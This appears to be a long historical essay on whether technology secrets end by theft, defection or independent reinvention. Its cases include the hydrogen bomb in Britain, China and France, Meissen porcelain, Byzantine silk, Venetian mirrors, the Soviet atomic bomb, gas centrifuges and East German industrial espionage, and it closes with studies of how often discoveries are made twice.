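British scientists began with much of what the Americans had known in 1946, when the United States ended its wartime cooperation with them. Chadwick (2026), in *The spark of the Super*, describes their later progress as independent. But Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the British had said to him in 1960 that they got the idea from debris of the Soviet test of November 1955. The Americans had given them the debris for a second opinion.

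If so, Britain reverse-engineered a Soviet bomb from a sample the United States supplied. But in January 1955, ten months before that Soviet test, Winston Churchill wrote to President Eisenhower that he and his experts were confident they had the secret of the hydrogen bomb. He may have been wrong about what his experts had.

British leaders tended to announce success early. According to RUSI's *A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy*, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan sent his congratulations after a test on 15 May 1957, before scientists had finished calculating how powerful the explosion was. *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, argued that another of that year's supposed hydrogen bombs was very probably a large fission bomb. Britain wanted to impress the Americans enough to restart cooperation, and it succeeded in 1958.

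The British case therefore counts as reverse engineering if Bethe remembered correctly, or as prompted reinvention if Churchill's experts really had the principle in January 1955, but not as theft in either case.

### China

Bethe said he could not explain how China had built a hydrogen bomb so quickly. The fullest explanation is *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (2024) by Hui Zhang, a Harvard physicist who works from Chinese memoirs, blogs and official histories. According to Zhang, the Soviet Union promised China a sample fission bomb and a sample of its single-stage thermonuclear design, but withdrew the offer in June 1959. Liu Jie, the minister in charge, had asked the leader of the visiting Soviet experts how a hydrogen bomb differed from a fission bomb, but did not get a satisfactory answer.

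China set up a small group of theorists in December 1960, almost four years before its first fission test. In 1963 a second group started from the Soviet single-stage design. Zhang doesn't know how the group obtained the design, which was missing some of the data. After about a year the group concluded that the design could not lead to a true hydrogen bomb.

The theorists then turned to the foreign press. With special permission, they borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from the Beijing library and reportedly read them all. They found one useful sentence, which said that a brilliant idea of Teller's had led to the hydrogen bomb. One theorist also noticed from magazine photographs that foreign warheads were the wrong shape for the Soviet design, and inferred that they worked differently.

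From February 1965 the researchers tried one model after another and rejected them all. That September more than fifty of them moved to Shanghai, where they ran computers day and night for about a hundred days. A programmer entered a wrong number and got a spectacular but false result, which showed the physicists which direction to take. By early November one of them, Yu Min, had worked out the staged principle, and calculations supported it.

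China may have had outside help from two sources. The first is Fuchs. Some accounts, including Reed's *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996*, say that Fuchs, newly released from prison, met a senior Chinese nuclear official in East Germany in July 1959. Zhang allows that Fuchs may have influenced an early Chinese model, but that model resembled the American design that had failed in 1950, and the Chinese discarded it too. The second is the Soviet single-stage design, which certainly reached China but also proved a dead end. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) argues that the split with Moscow helped China's weapons programme, which would probably have done worse had it kept relying on the Soviets.

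Zhang's sources are biased, since self-reliance was official policy and is still a source of national pride. But a team with a stolen design would have had no reason to spend months on models that failed, and people inventing a heroic story would probably have left out the typing error. China is a case of prompted reinvention, and the best documented of the four.

### France

France tested a fission bomb more than four years before China did, but tested a staged weapon twenty months after China. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) attributes much of the delay to the French authorities, who did not support thermonuclear research until 1966. Pierre Billaud was a prominent member of the French programme.

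The principle emerged soon after that support arrived. In March 1967 engineers noticed unexpected effects in their calculations, and in April the physicist Michel Carayol wrote a brief report proposing a weapon that used them. Later that year a hint came from Britain, reportedly from Sir William Cook, former scientific director of the British hydrogen-bomb tests. According to Billaud, this "timely tip from a foreign source" hastened the first test, in August 1968.

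The French participants have argued ever since about who deserves the credit. In one account the central figure is Robert Dautray, a physicist who took over the scientific direction of the work in 1967, while Billaud's account credits Carayol with the idea. This dispute also affects how much the hint mattered. If the French had several proposals and no good way of choosing between them, confirmation from someone who had built such a weapon could have saved them a year or more of testing the wrong ones, but it saved them much less if they already favoured Carayol's.

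Either way, Carayol's report came first, so the hint cannot have been the source of the idea. The French case counts as prompted reinvention. Billaud's evidence on this is fairly good, because someone who only wanted to glorify the French programme would not have mentioned the hint.

### Knowing that it could be done

None of the four followers reinvented the hydrogen bomb in the strict sense, because each knew that someone else had it. The general possibility was never much of a secret. Physics Today (1996) notes that *The Times* of London had reported in October 1945 that a physicist thought it possible to build a bomb a hundred times as powerful as those used against Japan. The American tests proved that someone had succeeded. From the sentence about Teller, the Chinese also learned that success had required a new idea, so they should not expect it from a larger version of the bomb they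 had. Knowing these things helps a rival, but the rival still has to find the idea.

Even the American discovery may have been helped by a hint. Arnold Kramish, who had passed intelligence between the US Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA, told De Geer that he had given Ulam a report on related Soviet experiments shortly before the breakthrough. Kramish believed that the report prompted Ulam's idea. The claim rests only on Kramish's belief, as relayed by De Geer, and Ulam had also been working on a similar idea for fission bombs.

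Continuing secrecy makes some of these questions hard to settle. Chadwick notes that the technical details of the 1951 breakthrough remain classified. The US government has also withheld most of what Bethe's committee concluded from the Soviet debris of 1953, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much a good laboratory could have learned from fallout at the time.

The dates show that the idea was the hardest part of the secret to get. Rivals took years to get it, although the Defense Science Board expected ideas to get out first. Going from the idea to a test was then quick, taking about twenty months in the United States, about nineteen in the Soviet Union, sixteen in France and fourteen in China. The likely reason is that all these states had already built fission bombs and so had most of the skill they needed.

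The idea also tended to come soon after a team gave up on a wrong one or got serious backing. American calculations showed in 1950 that Teller's original design would not work, and he and Ulam found the new one early the next year. The Soviets dropped their version of the original design in the winter of 1953–54 and found the staged principle that spring. The Chinese rejected their early models in the first half of 1965 and found the principle by November, and the French took about a year after their government began to support them. This favours the weak form of the claim, at least for states that already had fission bombs. China and France took well over a decade after the first American test to find the principle, but they spent little of that time on a well-supported search for it.

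## Porcelain: China's secret was reinvented, and Meissen's was carried off

Europeans could buy as much Chinese porcelain as they could afford, and collectors eventually owned thousands of pieces, whereas the states that followed the United States never got to examine an American hydrogen bomb. Even with samples to study, Europeans needed about 370 years to make their own porcelain. What was probably the first Chinese porcelain vase in Europe arrived in 1338 (Heimann, 2025, *The German Polymath Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus (1651-1708)*), and the first European success came in Saxony in 1708.

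Hard-paste porcelain, the Chinese kind, is white, very hard and translucent where it is thin. Potters make it from kaolin, a white clay that doesn't melt in the kiln, and a flux, a mineral that melts. The kaolin keeps the pot in shape while the melted flux fills the gaps with glass, which lets light through. The Chinese flux was a feldspar-bearing rock called petuntse, or "porcelain stone". Chinese potters called the kaolin the bone of porcelain and the stone its flesh. The kiln has to reach about 1,320 °C, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus*.

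Owning finished pieces didn't help much, because firing turns the clay and rock into crystals and glass that look like neither. Pollard explains in *Letters from China* that chemists had no good way to measure a pot's composition until the late eighteenth century. The glassy look also misled potters. Potters in Florence under the Medici, and later French factories such as Saint-Cloud, mixed in glassy ingredients to get the translucency. The French product, soft-paste porcelain, was a different substance from the hard paste made in China. In *Phase and compositional analysis of a Sèvres soft paste porcelain plate*, Maggetti and d'Albis found 73% silica and 16% lime in a French plate from 1781. Hard paste contains much more clay, and therefore more alumina. *Archaeometric Characterization of the Industrial Production of Porcelains* gives more than 32% alumina for pieces that Meissen, the Saxon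 factory, made between about 1725 and 1782.

Spying did not work either. The Southeast Asian Ceramic Society's *Don't Be Fooled by False Signs* describes attempts that produced only false leads, such as a rumour that the Chinese ground up seashells and buried them for 70 years. China's neighbours did learn the secret, which by the society's account "seeped into Korea" and had reached Japan by the sixteenth century. China's secret therefore ended in Korea, though "seeped" could mean anything from defection to patient copying. The European case is about how a distant rival later came to make porcelain.

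### The search in Saxony

Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, a Saxon nobleman and mathematician, built large burning lenses to concentrate sunlight. The lenses probably reached temperatures of up to 2,000 °C, much hotter than any furnace he could use. Queiroz and Agathopoulos point out in *The Discovery of European Porcelain Technology* that he could also watch each sample as it heated and run many trials quickly. In February 1694 he wrote to the philosopher Leibniz that his experiments had given him the idea of making porcelain.

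His most important finding was that white clay from Colditz in Saxony, which would not melt even under the lens, became dense, hard and translucent when he added a little alabaster, limestone or chalk as a flux. In a treatise of 1697 he noted that flint and chalk, each very hard to melt alone, melt easily together in the right proportions. Chemists now call this the eutectic principle. Historians disagree about whether he knew that porcelain only partly melts. Heimann thinks he did, while Queiroz and Agathopoulos think he took it for a kind of glass.

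A lens heats only a small spot, so Tschirnhaus could not fire a whole pot with one. He also had little money, so he had to put porcelain aside for several years to sell lenses and run glassworks. Augustus the Strong, the ruler of Saxony, at first turned down Tschirnhaus's proposal for a porcelain factory, according to MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics. Augustus was more interested in Johann Friedrich Böttger, a young pharmacist's apprentice who claimed he could make gold. He had Böttger kidnapped and locked up, and in 1704 he put Tschirnhaus in charge of the prisoner.

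Augustus began to back the work seriously in 1706, when he ordered the hiring of metalworkers from the mining town of Freiberg, who knew about furnaces. Gottfried Pabst von Ohain, a mining official, directed them. The new furnaces at Meissen were so hot that Böttger's crucibles cracked or partly melted. That May the three men devised a tougher mixture for the crucibles, which also made a fine red stoneware that they could sell. Johann Jacob Bartholomäi, a physician, then tested clays from all over Saxony.

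A laboratory record of 15 January 1708 describes seven firings. Four of the samples came out white and translucent. They contained 87.5–90% Colditz clay and 10–12.5% alabaster. A purer white clay arrived from the Ore Mountains that July, and Tschirnhaus made a cup with it. He died in October. In March 1709 Böttger told Augustus that he himself had invented porcelain, and the factory opened in 1710.

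Heimann, who openly champions Tschirnhaus, suspects that Böttger used Tschirnhaus's papers after his death. But both men worked for Augustus, so who deserves the credit doesn't affect whether Saxony got the method from China. Zumbulyadis (2010), in *Bottger's eureka!*, credits both men and a circle of laboratory assistants and kiln builders. The seven firings of 1708 look like the work of people varying a recipe on purpose, and Heimann reports that a recent experiment disproved an old story that Böttger's crucibles turned into porcelain by accident.

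The firings succeeded only two years after the Freiberg men were hired. As with China's and France's hydrogen bombs, for most of the long delay nobody was running a well-supported search. But money alone was not enough, since the Medici made their imitation porcelain for about a decade in the sixteenth century and got no further than a material halfway between soft and hard paste. Tschirnhaus had much hotter test equipment and knew what a flux could do. This fits the "ripeness-of-time" theory, although the conditions took centuries to develop.

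### What the different recipe proves

The Saxons used alabaster as their flux, unlike the Chinese. Ohain recorded the early recipe in a manuscript of 1720–21 as nine parts Colditz clay, nine parts white clay from the Ore Mountains and three parts alabaster.

| Porcelain | Clay | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Kaolin | Feldspar-bearing stone |
| Saxon trials, January 1708 | 87.5–90% Colditz clay | 10–12.5% alabaster |
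| Ohain's recipe | 43% Colditz clay, 43% kaolin | 14% alabaster |
| Meissen from 1710 | Local clays | Limestone |
| Meissen from about 1720–30 | Local clays | Feldspar-rich rock |

Alabaster is a calcium mineral, about a third lime by weight, and the rest escapes as gas in the kiln. Ohain's mixture should therefore have left a fired body with roughly 6% lime. In *Characterization of 18th-Century Meissen Porcelain Using SEM–EDS*, Domoney, Shortland and Kuhn (2012) measured fragments from 1725 to 1763 and found compositions that fit the later, potassium-rich flux. Those pieces are too late to confirm that alabaster was used, but the trial record, which dates from the time of the discovery, agrees with Ohain.

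Alabaster was also a poor choice of flux. Above 1,000 °C it gives off a sulphurous gas after the clay has begun to seal, and the trapped gas made pots bloat and crack. Limestone gives off its gas by about 850 °C, early enough for it to escape. Anyone who had the Chinese method would have looked for a rock that melts, and would hardly have begun with alabaster. Saxony had a suitable rock, but Meissen adopted it only about 1720.

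A different recipe does not prove independent invention by itself, since a thief may have to adapt a stolen recipe to local materials. The evidence is strong in this case because the papers also show where the idea of using alabaster came from. Tschirnhaus had named it as a possible flux in 1697, eleven years before the successful trials. Only the early recipe counts as evidence of independent invention, however, because by the time Meissen changed to a flux like China's, a description of the Chinese method had reached European readers or was on its way to them, so that change could have had outside help.

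The Saxon discovery counts as prompted reinvention. Tschirnhaus learned from his lens experiments that porcelain could melt, which is a small piece of reverse engineering, but he did not learn from them which rocks to use.

### What d'Entrecolles gave to France and England

François Xavier d'Entrecolles was a French Jesuit who visited converts in Jingdezhen, the centre of Chinese porcelain-making. In *The First Letter from Père d'Entrecolles*, dated 1 September 1712, he wrote that he had learned how the potters worked during these visits and thought a detailed description would be of some use in Europe. He sent a second letter in 1722. He did not know that Saxony already had a porcelain factory.

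His letters cannot have helped Tschirnhaus, but they influenced others. A Victorian magazine article at Dickens Journals Online contrasts Böttger with the French scientist René de Réaumur, who took up the problem because of the first letter. A catalogue entry for the British Library's copy of d'Entrecolles calls the letters fundamental to establishing porcelain at Sèvres, the French royal factory.

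That probably overstates how useful the letters were. According to the collectors' website *Antique Chinese and Japanese Porcelain collector's help and info page*, d'Entrecolles seems to have mixed up the names of the two main ingredients, and so probably swapped their proportions. Pollard considers the samples of raw and fired material that missionaries sent from China more important than the letters. *Non-Invasive On-Site XRF and Raman Classification and Dating of Ancient Ceramics* (Colomban et al., 2023) mentions that a French minister, Henri Bertin, was still corresponding about Chinese know-how between about 1753 and 1780. This suggests that the letters of 1712 and 1722 had not told the French enough.

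French makers also needed their own kaolin, and the industry later drew on deposits at Saint-Yrieix, near Limoges. D'Entrecolles gave them the idea that porcelain takes one earth that melts and one that doesn't, and some guidance on what to look for, but they had to work out much of the recipe themselves. Since the idea came from Chinese workers, perhaps without the authorities' consent, French hard paste is a mixed case.

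How much England borrowed is harder to judge. Measured hard-paste bodies from Plymouth and Bristol contain about 24% alumina, close to the level at a later French factory and well below Meissen's. This suggests that the English makers did not simply copy Meissen, but it is not evidence that they followed d'Entrecolles. Heimann mentions a theory that English potters created bone china, a new kind of porcelain, after they mistakenly took the Chinese word "bone" literally and began adding bone ash to their clay.

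### From Meissen to Vienna

Augustus knew he now had a secret of his own. In 1710 he announced the discovery in four languages, and within weeks ordered the factory moved from Dresden to a castle at Meissen for security. The Saxon authorities also made it difficult for workers to leave, according to VisualArtsDB's *Cup and Saucer*. Tschirnhaus had been just as careful, and by Heimann's account had not told even Böttger the exact composition of his cup.

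Some left anyway. Claudius Innocentius Du Paquier, an official at the Viennese court, founded a porcelain factory in 1718. The Gardiner Museum's *Austrian Porcelain* says he avoided long and expensive experiments by getting the secret and key staff from Meissen "through stealth and bribery". His recruits included Meissen's former kiln master, and by about 1719 Vienna was producing hard paste, according to the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *German and Austrian Porcelain in the Eighteenth Century*. That was eleven years after the trials of January 1708, so Meissen's secret lasted just long enough to pass the ten-year test.

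*The Early Viennese Porcelain of Claudius Innocentius du Paquier* (Sturm-Bednarczyk and O'Donovan, 2005) disputes the usual story, arguing that Vienna did not steal the recipe for its paste because it used a different compound. The Metropolitan Museum calls the Viennese and Meissen bodies quite similar. The Viennese case counts as defection even if the recipes did differ, because a kiln master from Meissen would have known how to build and run the kilns and how a good mixture behaves in the fire. He could then have adjusted the proportions to suit other clays. Saxony had no potter from Jingdezhen to do the same, so a difference in recipe is much better evidence of independence there than in Vienna.

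Distance explains much of the contrast between the two secrets. Many people in Jingdezhen must have known the Chinese method, since a visiting priest could learn so much of it from them. But Europe's rulers could not easily hire people who lived on the other side of the world. Far fewer people knew Meissen's method, though any of them could travel overland to Vienna and work for a German-speaking employer. They were also more useful to a nearby rival than a Chinese potter would have been, because they had worked with European clays and kilns. France had already obtained mirror-making by luring craftsmen from Venice.

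The chance that a secret is reinvented depends mainly on how hard the problem is and who is working on it, while the chance that someone defects with it depends on how easily a rival can reach the people who know it. Meissen's secret ended by defection, even though outsiders had just shown that porcelain could be reinvented. The French had letters and samples from China but were still looking for information in the 1750s, so another rival might not have reinvented it soon. This counts against the weak form of the claim in Meissen's case.

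Once a rival could recruit trained workers, he had little reason to repeat the research. Tschirnhaus had spent his small fortune on it and died practically insolvent. Du Paquier had no money from the emperor to pay for years of experiments, and a bribe cost him far less.

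## Secrets that theft did end, and what theft transfers

Du Paquier was not the only person to decide that taking a method was easier than finding one. The best case against the claim starts with three secrets that rivals are supposed to have taken: silk, Venetian mirrors and the American atomic bomb.

Most of what we know about the silk theft comes from one paragraph by Procopius. *The Roman Silk Industry*, an extract from his history of the Byzantine emperor Justinian's wars, describes monks who had learned silk-making in a country he calls Serinda. They told Justinian that live silkworms could not survive the journey but that eggs could, and he promised to reward them if they went back for some. Maksymiuk (2021), in *'Industrial espionage' of Justinian I (527-565)*, dates their return to 553 at the earliest and thinks they got the eggs in Sogdiana, in Central Asia. If so, China had already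 lost the secret, and the story doesn't show how. Procopius mentions no guards and no ban on exporting eggs, and Feltham (2009), in *Justinian and the International Silk Trade*, complains that later writers have turned his paragraph into "elegant historical fantasies" about espionage. Silk is still a hard case for the weak form, because research in Constantinople could not have produced a silkworm.

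For mirrors, France recruited the Venetians who made them. According to Scoville (1941), in *Technology and the French Glass Industry, 1640–1740*, Venetian law set the death penalty for artisans who took the secrets of plate glass abroad, and the state sent agents to poison or stab them. Many glassmakers left anyway, and The Courtauld's *From Venice to London* recounts that Italians had settled in glassmaking centres across Europe by the sixteenth century. In 1665 the French minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert began bringing workers from Murano, Venice's glassmaking island, to make mirrors in France. Zecchin, in *Le avventure dei vetrai muranesi emigrati in Francia nella seconda metà del '600*, says that three of them went because they had beaten a priest and feared arrest. By his account, which would make this defection, about ten Murano men unwillingly taught the French for almost three years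 and gave away secrets when they were drunk. Donefer-Hickie, in *Colbert and the King, Les Gentilhommes-Verriers*, argues instead that the workers kept a promise to the Venetian ambassador not to teach anyone, and that most had gone home by 1670.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The theft of the American fission bomb is much better documented. Although Klaus Fuchs's information on the hydrogen bomb turned out to be of little use, he passed on valuable information about the fission bomb. He explained implosion, in which conventional explosives compress the nuclear material until it detonates, and supplied a sketch of the bomb with its components and important dimensions. The main beneficiary was Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet programme, according to an account of the historian David Holloway's research (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). Kurchatov wrote to a party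 official that espionage had provided "very important guidelines".

Fuchs was one of at least four Soviet spies at Los Alamos. The fourth, an engineer called Oscar Seborer, passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946, but his role stayed hidden for 70 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). With several sources in the same laboratory, Soviet intelligence could check one spy's reports against another's, which helped Kurchatov decide how far to trust the material.

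The Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. Holloway thinks espionage saved the Soviets months or even years, and the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. If the spies saved two years, the secret would have lasted just over six years without them, so they shortened that time by a third. If they saved six months, they shortened it by about a ninth.

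Nobody can check these estimates directly, because they depend on what Soviet scientists would have done without the papers. The speed of the Soviet success is also weak evidence of how much the papers helped. Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* notes that the test came much sooner than expected, but forecasters may have underestimated Soviet physicists.

Britain is a better check on how much the stolen papers mattered. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew the project first hand, so Britain had no need to steal from it. Yet it tested its first bomb in October 1952, more than three years after the Soviet Union. The two countries differed in resources and urgency, so the comparison doesn't show that the papers were worthless, but it does suggest that much of the time needed to build a bomb went on things other than acquiring knowledge. One of these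 was probably producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes. This is the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008).

The Soviet bomb counts as theft, since even Khariton acknowledged that it was a copy of the American one. But the secret lasted only four years, which is too short to be long-held, so the case is not evidence against the strong form. Whether it supports the weak form depends on how much two more years of American monopoly would have mattered. The Federation of American Scientists thinks they would have mattered little, because the West was not inclined to use its advantage for risky expansion or a preventive war. But an American government with other intentions could have done a great deal in that time.

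### Two routes to the gas centrifuge

Some states got the gas centrifuge by theft and others developed it largely on their own, so the two routes can be compared within one technology. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Pakistan began with European designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan took home in the 1970s after working for a Dutch contractor. Wood and colleagues trace the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Centrifuges appear to spread by theft and resale if one looks only at those four countries.

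In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT and former science adviser to the US State Department, studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, drawing partly on previously secret material. He concluded that nearly all states could make the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign assistance or export-controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that, by his count, 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources".

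Kemp also explains why this became easier. Lack of access to the technology held countries back at first but stopped doing so in the 1970s and 1980s, because the machine stayed the same while more countries developed the engineering ability to build it. The hazard of reinvention therefore rose over time, as the weak form requires for any secret that has already lasted a decade or more.

But his 14 countries are not all clear cases of independent reinvention, because a country that managed with few people and little equipment may still have read foreign papers or hired a foreign adviser. The finding also covers only the basic machine, and a thief may get a better one. And it doesn't show what Pakistan could have done alone. Kemp thought in 2014 that many or most of "today's developing countries" could probably muster the resources, but Pakistan would have had to do so forty years earlier.

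Even with these reservations, the count implies that other countries that wanted the technology would still have got it if Khan had stayed in the Netherlands, though he probably saved Pakistan time and failed experiments. Kemp therefore thinks governments rely too much on controlling the supply of technology and should pay more attention to the political and cultural reasons states want nuclear weapons.

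### What a thief gets and what he lacks

Even when a rival stole a secret or hired the people who knew it, the idea, the recipe and the skill often came from different sources.

| Case | Idea | Recipe | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine silk | Imported silk | The monks | The monks, then years of practice |
| French blown mirrors | Imported mirrors | Workers from Murano, if they taught it | Workers from Murano, while they stayed |
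| Soviet fission bomb | Spies, before Hiroshima | Largely spies | Soviet scientists and engineers |
| Pakistani centrifuges | Khan's work in the Netherlands | Stolen European designs | Khan and other Pakistani engineers |

A spy can copy a recipe much more easily than a skill. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied the design of nuclear weapons, distinguished explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge in 1995, and Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* repeats their definition. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can store it, copy it and hand it over in a document or file. A rival who steals only the documents still has to develop the tacit knowledge, such as skill, through practice or hire someone who already has it.

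A thief lacks more than skill. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives what he calls an incomplete list of what a state needs for a nuclear weapon, apart from the will to build one: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, an organisation that can manage a huge construction project, and somewhere to test the result. These people can learn what to build from stolen drawings and avoid some mistakes, but the state still has to find nearly everything on the list for itself.

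Byzantium had a similar problem with silk. It had silkworm eggs by the mid-550s, but Maksymiuk points out that it needed more than a couple of years to breed the worms and set up a textile industry, and meanwhile went on importing silk. Its 562 peace treaty with Iran still contained trade clauses. In 568 it opened relations with the Turks, according to a Byzantine historian of the time, to avoid Iranian middlemen.

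France overtook Venice in large mirrors with a new process that made much of the Venetians' skill unnecessary, after Colbert had paid heavily for that skill. Francesca Trivellato, in a chapter of *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (Epstein and Prak, 2008), finds that the number of master mirror makers in Venice was still growing after Colbert's recruits left, from 712 in 1660 to 809 in 1672. She places the turning point in 1688, when the French patented a way of casting mirrors by pouring molten glass onto a large surface. Casting made larger plates than blowing could, took half the time and needed far fewer skilled workers. It made the Venetian secret obsolete for large mirrors, regardless of what the recruits had revealed.

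Murano did not adopt casting until the mid-nineteenth century. Trivellato explains that casting required much more capital than Venetian producers were used to investing, and that they could make good money from small mirrors and glass beads. A rival may therefore choose not to copy a method even when it has had well over a century to do so.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that a country that has a weapon's design is now less likely to be able to build it. They compare Germany, which built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, with China, which was struggling to match American stealth fighters a century later. They attribute the difference to the growing complexity of weapons, which has changed how countries produce them and made the best ones much harder to imitate, even with cyber espionage and better communications.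 They reject the common view that latecomers enjoy an "advantage of backwardness" because they can copy the leader's research cheaply.

Two cases are not many for such a broad conclusion, and fighter aircraft are among the most complex products made. A bigger problem with using the argument to support reinvention is that complexity makes reinvention harder too. A country that cannot build a fighter from stolen plans is unlikely to design an equally good one from scratch. Suppose that complexity halves the hazards of both theft and reinvention. The secret then lasts twice as long on average, but theft still ends the same share of cases. Complexity favours reinvention only if it hampers thieves more than it hampers independent designers, and Gilli and Gilli's comparison doesn't test that.

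### What East Germany gained from spying

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, measured how much East Germany gained from espionage as a whole, which stories about individual thefts cannot show. They could do this because the archives of the Stasi, East Germany's spy agency, became available to researchers. They traced the information that informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989 and related it, industry by industry, to the productivity gap between the two Germanies. One of their charts, which the American Economic Association (2020) reproduces, compares East Germany's output of microcomputers and personal computers with the inflow of intelligence reports.

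They measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital, and found that the inflow of information significantly narrowed the gap between East and West Germany. They estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

That is 13.3% of the ratio, not 13.3 percentage points. If, for example, East German industry was half as productive as West German industry in 1989, it would have been about 43% as productive without the spies. Twenty years of espionage would then have narrowed the gap from about 57 percentage points to 50.

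Such a study has difficulty separating the effects of espionage from those of other government support for the same industries. Planners who considered computers important might have given the computer industry both more spies and more money, and the study could then attribute to espionage gains that came from the money. Higher productivity also does not show that a long-held secret had ended, since many of the stolen details may have been common knowledge among West German firms.

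Glitz and Meyersson also found that relatively few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gains, so a spy agency may get most of its benefit from a handful of the many documents it collects. The gains were particularly large in industries already close to the West German technological frontier, presumably because those industries had the engineers and equipment to use the stolen information.

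But the rivals best able to use a stolen method are often the ones most likely to discover it themselves. Kurchatov's physicists could use Fuchs's sketch well partly because they could have designed a bomb without it. Theft may therefore come first most often in cases where reinvention would soon have followed. If so, a count of thefts is stronger evidence against the strong form of the claim than against the weak form.

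### When theft comes first

Theft or defection is most likely to end a secret before reinvention does when the secret is compact, many people know it, and a rival within reach can use it.

A compact secret is one a person can carry away, such as a packet of eggs or a sketch with dimensions. The file that holds an AI model's weights is also compact. The ability to build a stealth fighter is spread across thousands of people and their suppliers, so no one person can carry it away. But a person can carry a good deal of skill in his head, as Meissen's kiln master did when he went to Vienna.

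A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it, because each of them could give it away. If each insider has a one in 10,000 chance per year of giving the secret to a rival, the chance of a leak is about 0.1% a year for a group of ten and about 10% for a group of a thousand. Large projects do leak. The Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, pioneered or refined the practice of dividing information into compartments, yet it generated more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most of those leaks may not have reached a foreign power. At GCHQ only a small circle worked on public-key cryptography, and as far as anyone knows, outsiders reinvented it before any insider gave it away.

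A distant rival can also steal a secret. Workers could travel from Meissen to Vienna, but Moscow was a long way from Los Alamos, and the Soviet Union made up for the distance with sympathisers inside the project. The espionage historian John Earl Haynes told Smithsonian Magazine that some of the spies were committed communists, and that others thought war less likely if no country had a monopoly on the bomb. The United States was at war with Germany and Japan, but Nuclear Museum's *Espionage* (2014) identifies the Soviet Union, then an American ally, as the country that infiltrated the project.

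The same spy service was much less successful with the hydrogen bomb. The staged principle could be described at least as briefly as the design of the fission bomb, and the Soviet Union was just as able to use it. But Fuchs had confessed before the Americans discovered the principle, and unless he had an unidentified successor, the Soviet Union no longer had an insider who could pass it on.

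## How often, and why, the same thing is found twice

Soviet physicists found the staged principle about three years after the Americans did, apparently without learning it from a spy. Many sociologists of science would expect this, because they think that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, several people will probably make the same discovery, so it matters little if one of them keeps it secret. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas supported this view with a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace).

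In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that only one person seems to have made, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who died leaving many findings that nobody knew about and that other scientists later rediscovered. His case resembles a technology secret more closely than most, because the later discoverers could not have read about his work.

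A list of double discoveries shows only that they happen. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that to know how often they happen, one also needs to count the discoveries made only once. Merton (1963) admitted in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that historians know which scientists solved a problem, but usually not how many others worked on it and failed. He wrote that the inevitability of discovery "holds only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions".

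The lists can also understate how often a discovery would be made again if it were kept secret. Once a discovery is public, the people most able to make it again read about it and work on something else. A discovery with only one recorded discoverer might have had a second if the first had not published.

### Counting the doubles

A better method is to start with a large set of research projects and count how many were duplicated by someone else. Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American scientists and mathematicians in 1966 and published the results in *Competition in Science* (1974). More than 60% said that someone else had published a discovery of theirs first at least once. That figure covers whole careers, so it is a poor guide to the risk for any one project. Clancy gives more weight to another result of the survey, that 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were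 working on at the time. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%.

Structural biology offers better data. Journals require researchers who work out a protein's three-dimensional shape to upload it to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the upload confidential until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. If two teams upload the same protein during that time, neither can have copied the other's upload. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these overlaps to find 1,611 races among about 67,000 projects from 1999 to 2017. Just under 5% of the projects were in a race, and a project's chance of losing one was 2.9%.

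In one of these races, teams in California and Leiden were studying the same protein complex. The Leiden team collected its data seven months before the California team but uploaded its result a week after them, in April 2013. The two models were nearly identical. The California team published in *Science*, and reviewers were still considering the Leiden team's paper when the team learned that it had lost.

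Scientists can overestimate this risk. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists how likely another team was to beat them between submission and publication of a very promising project. The average answer was 27%, but the actual figure was 8.1% in the most comparable part of the data, which covered races for papers in three leading journals. If someone holding a secret believes rivals are close behind, that belief is therefore weak evidence that they are.

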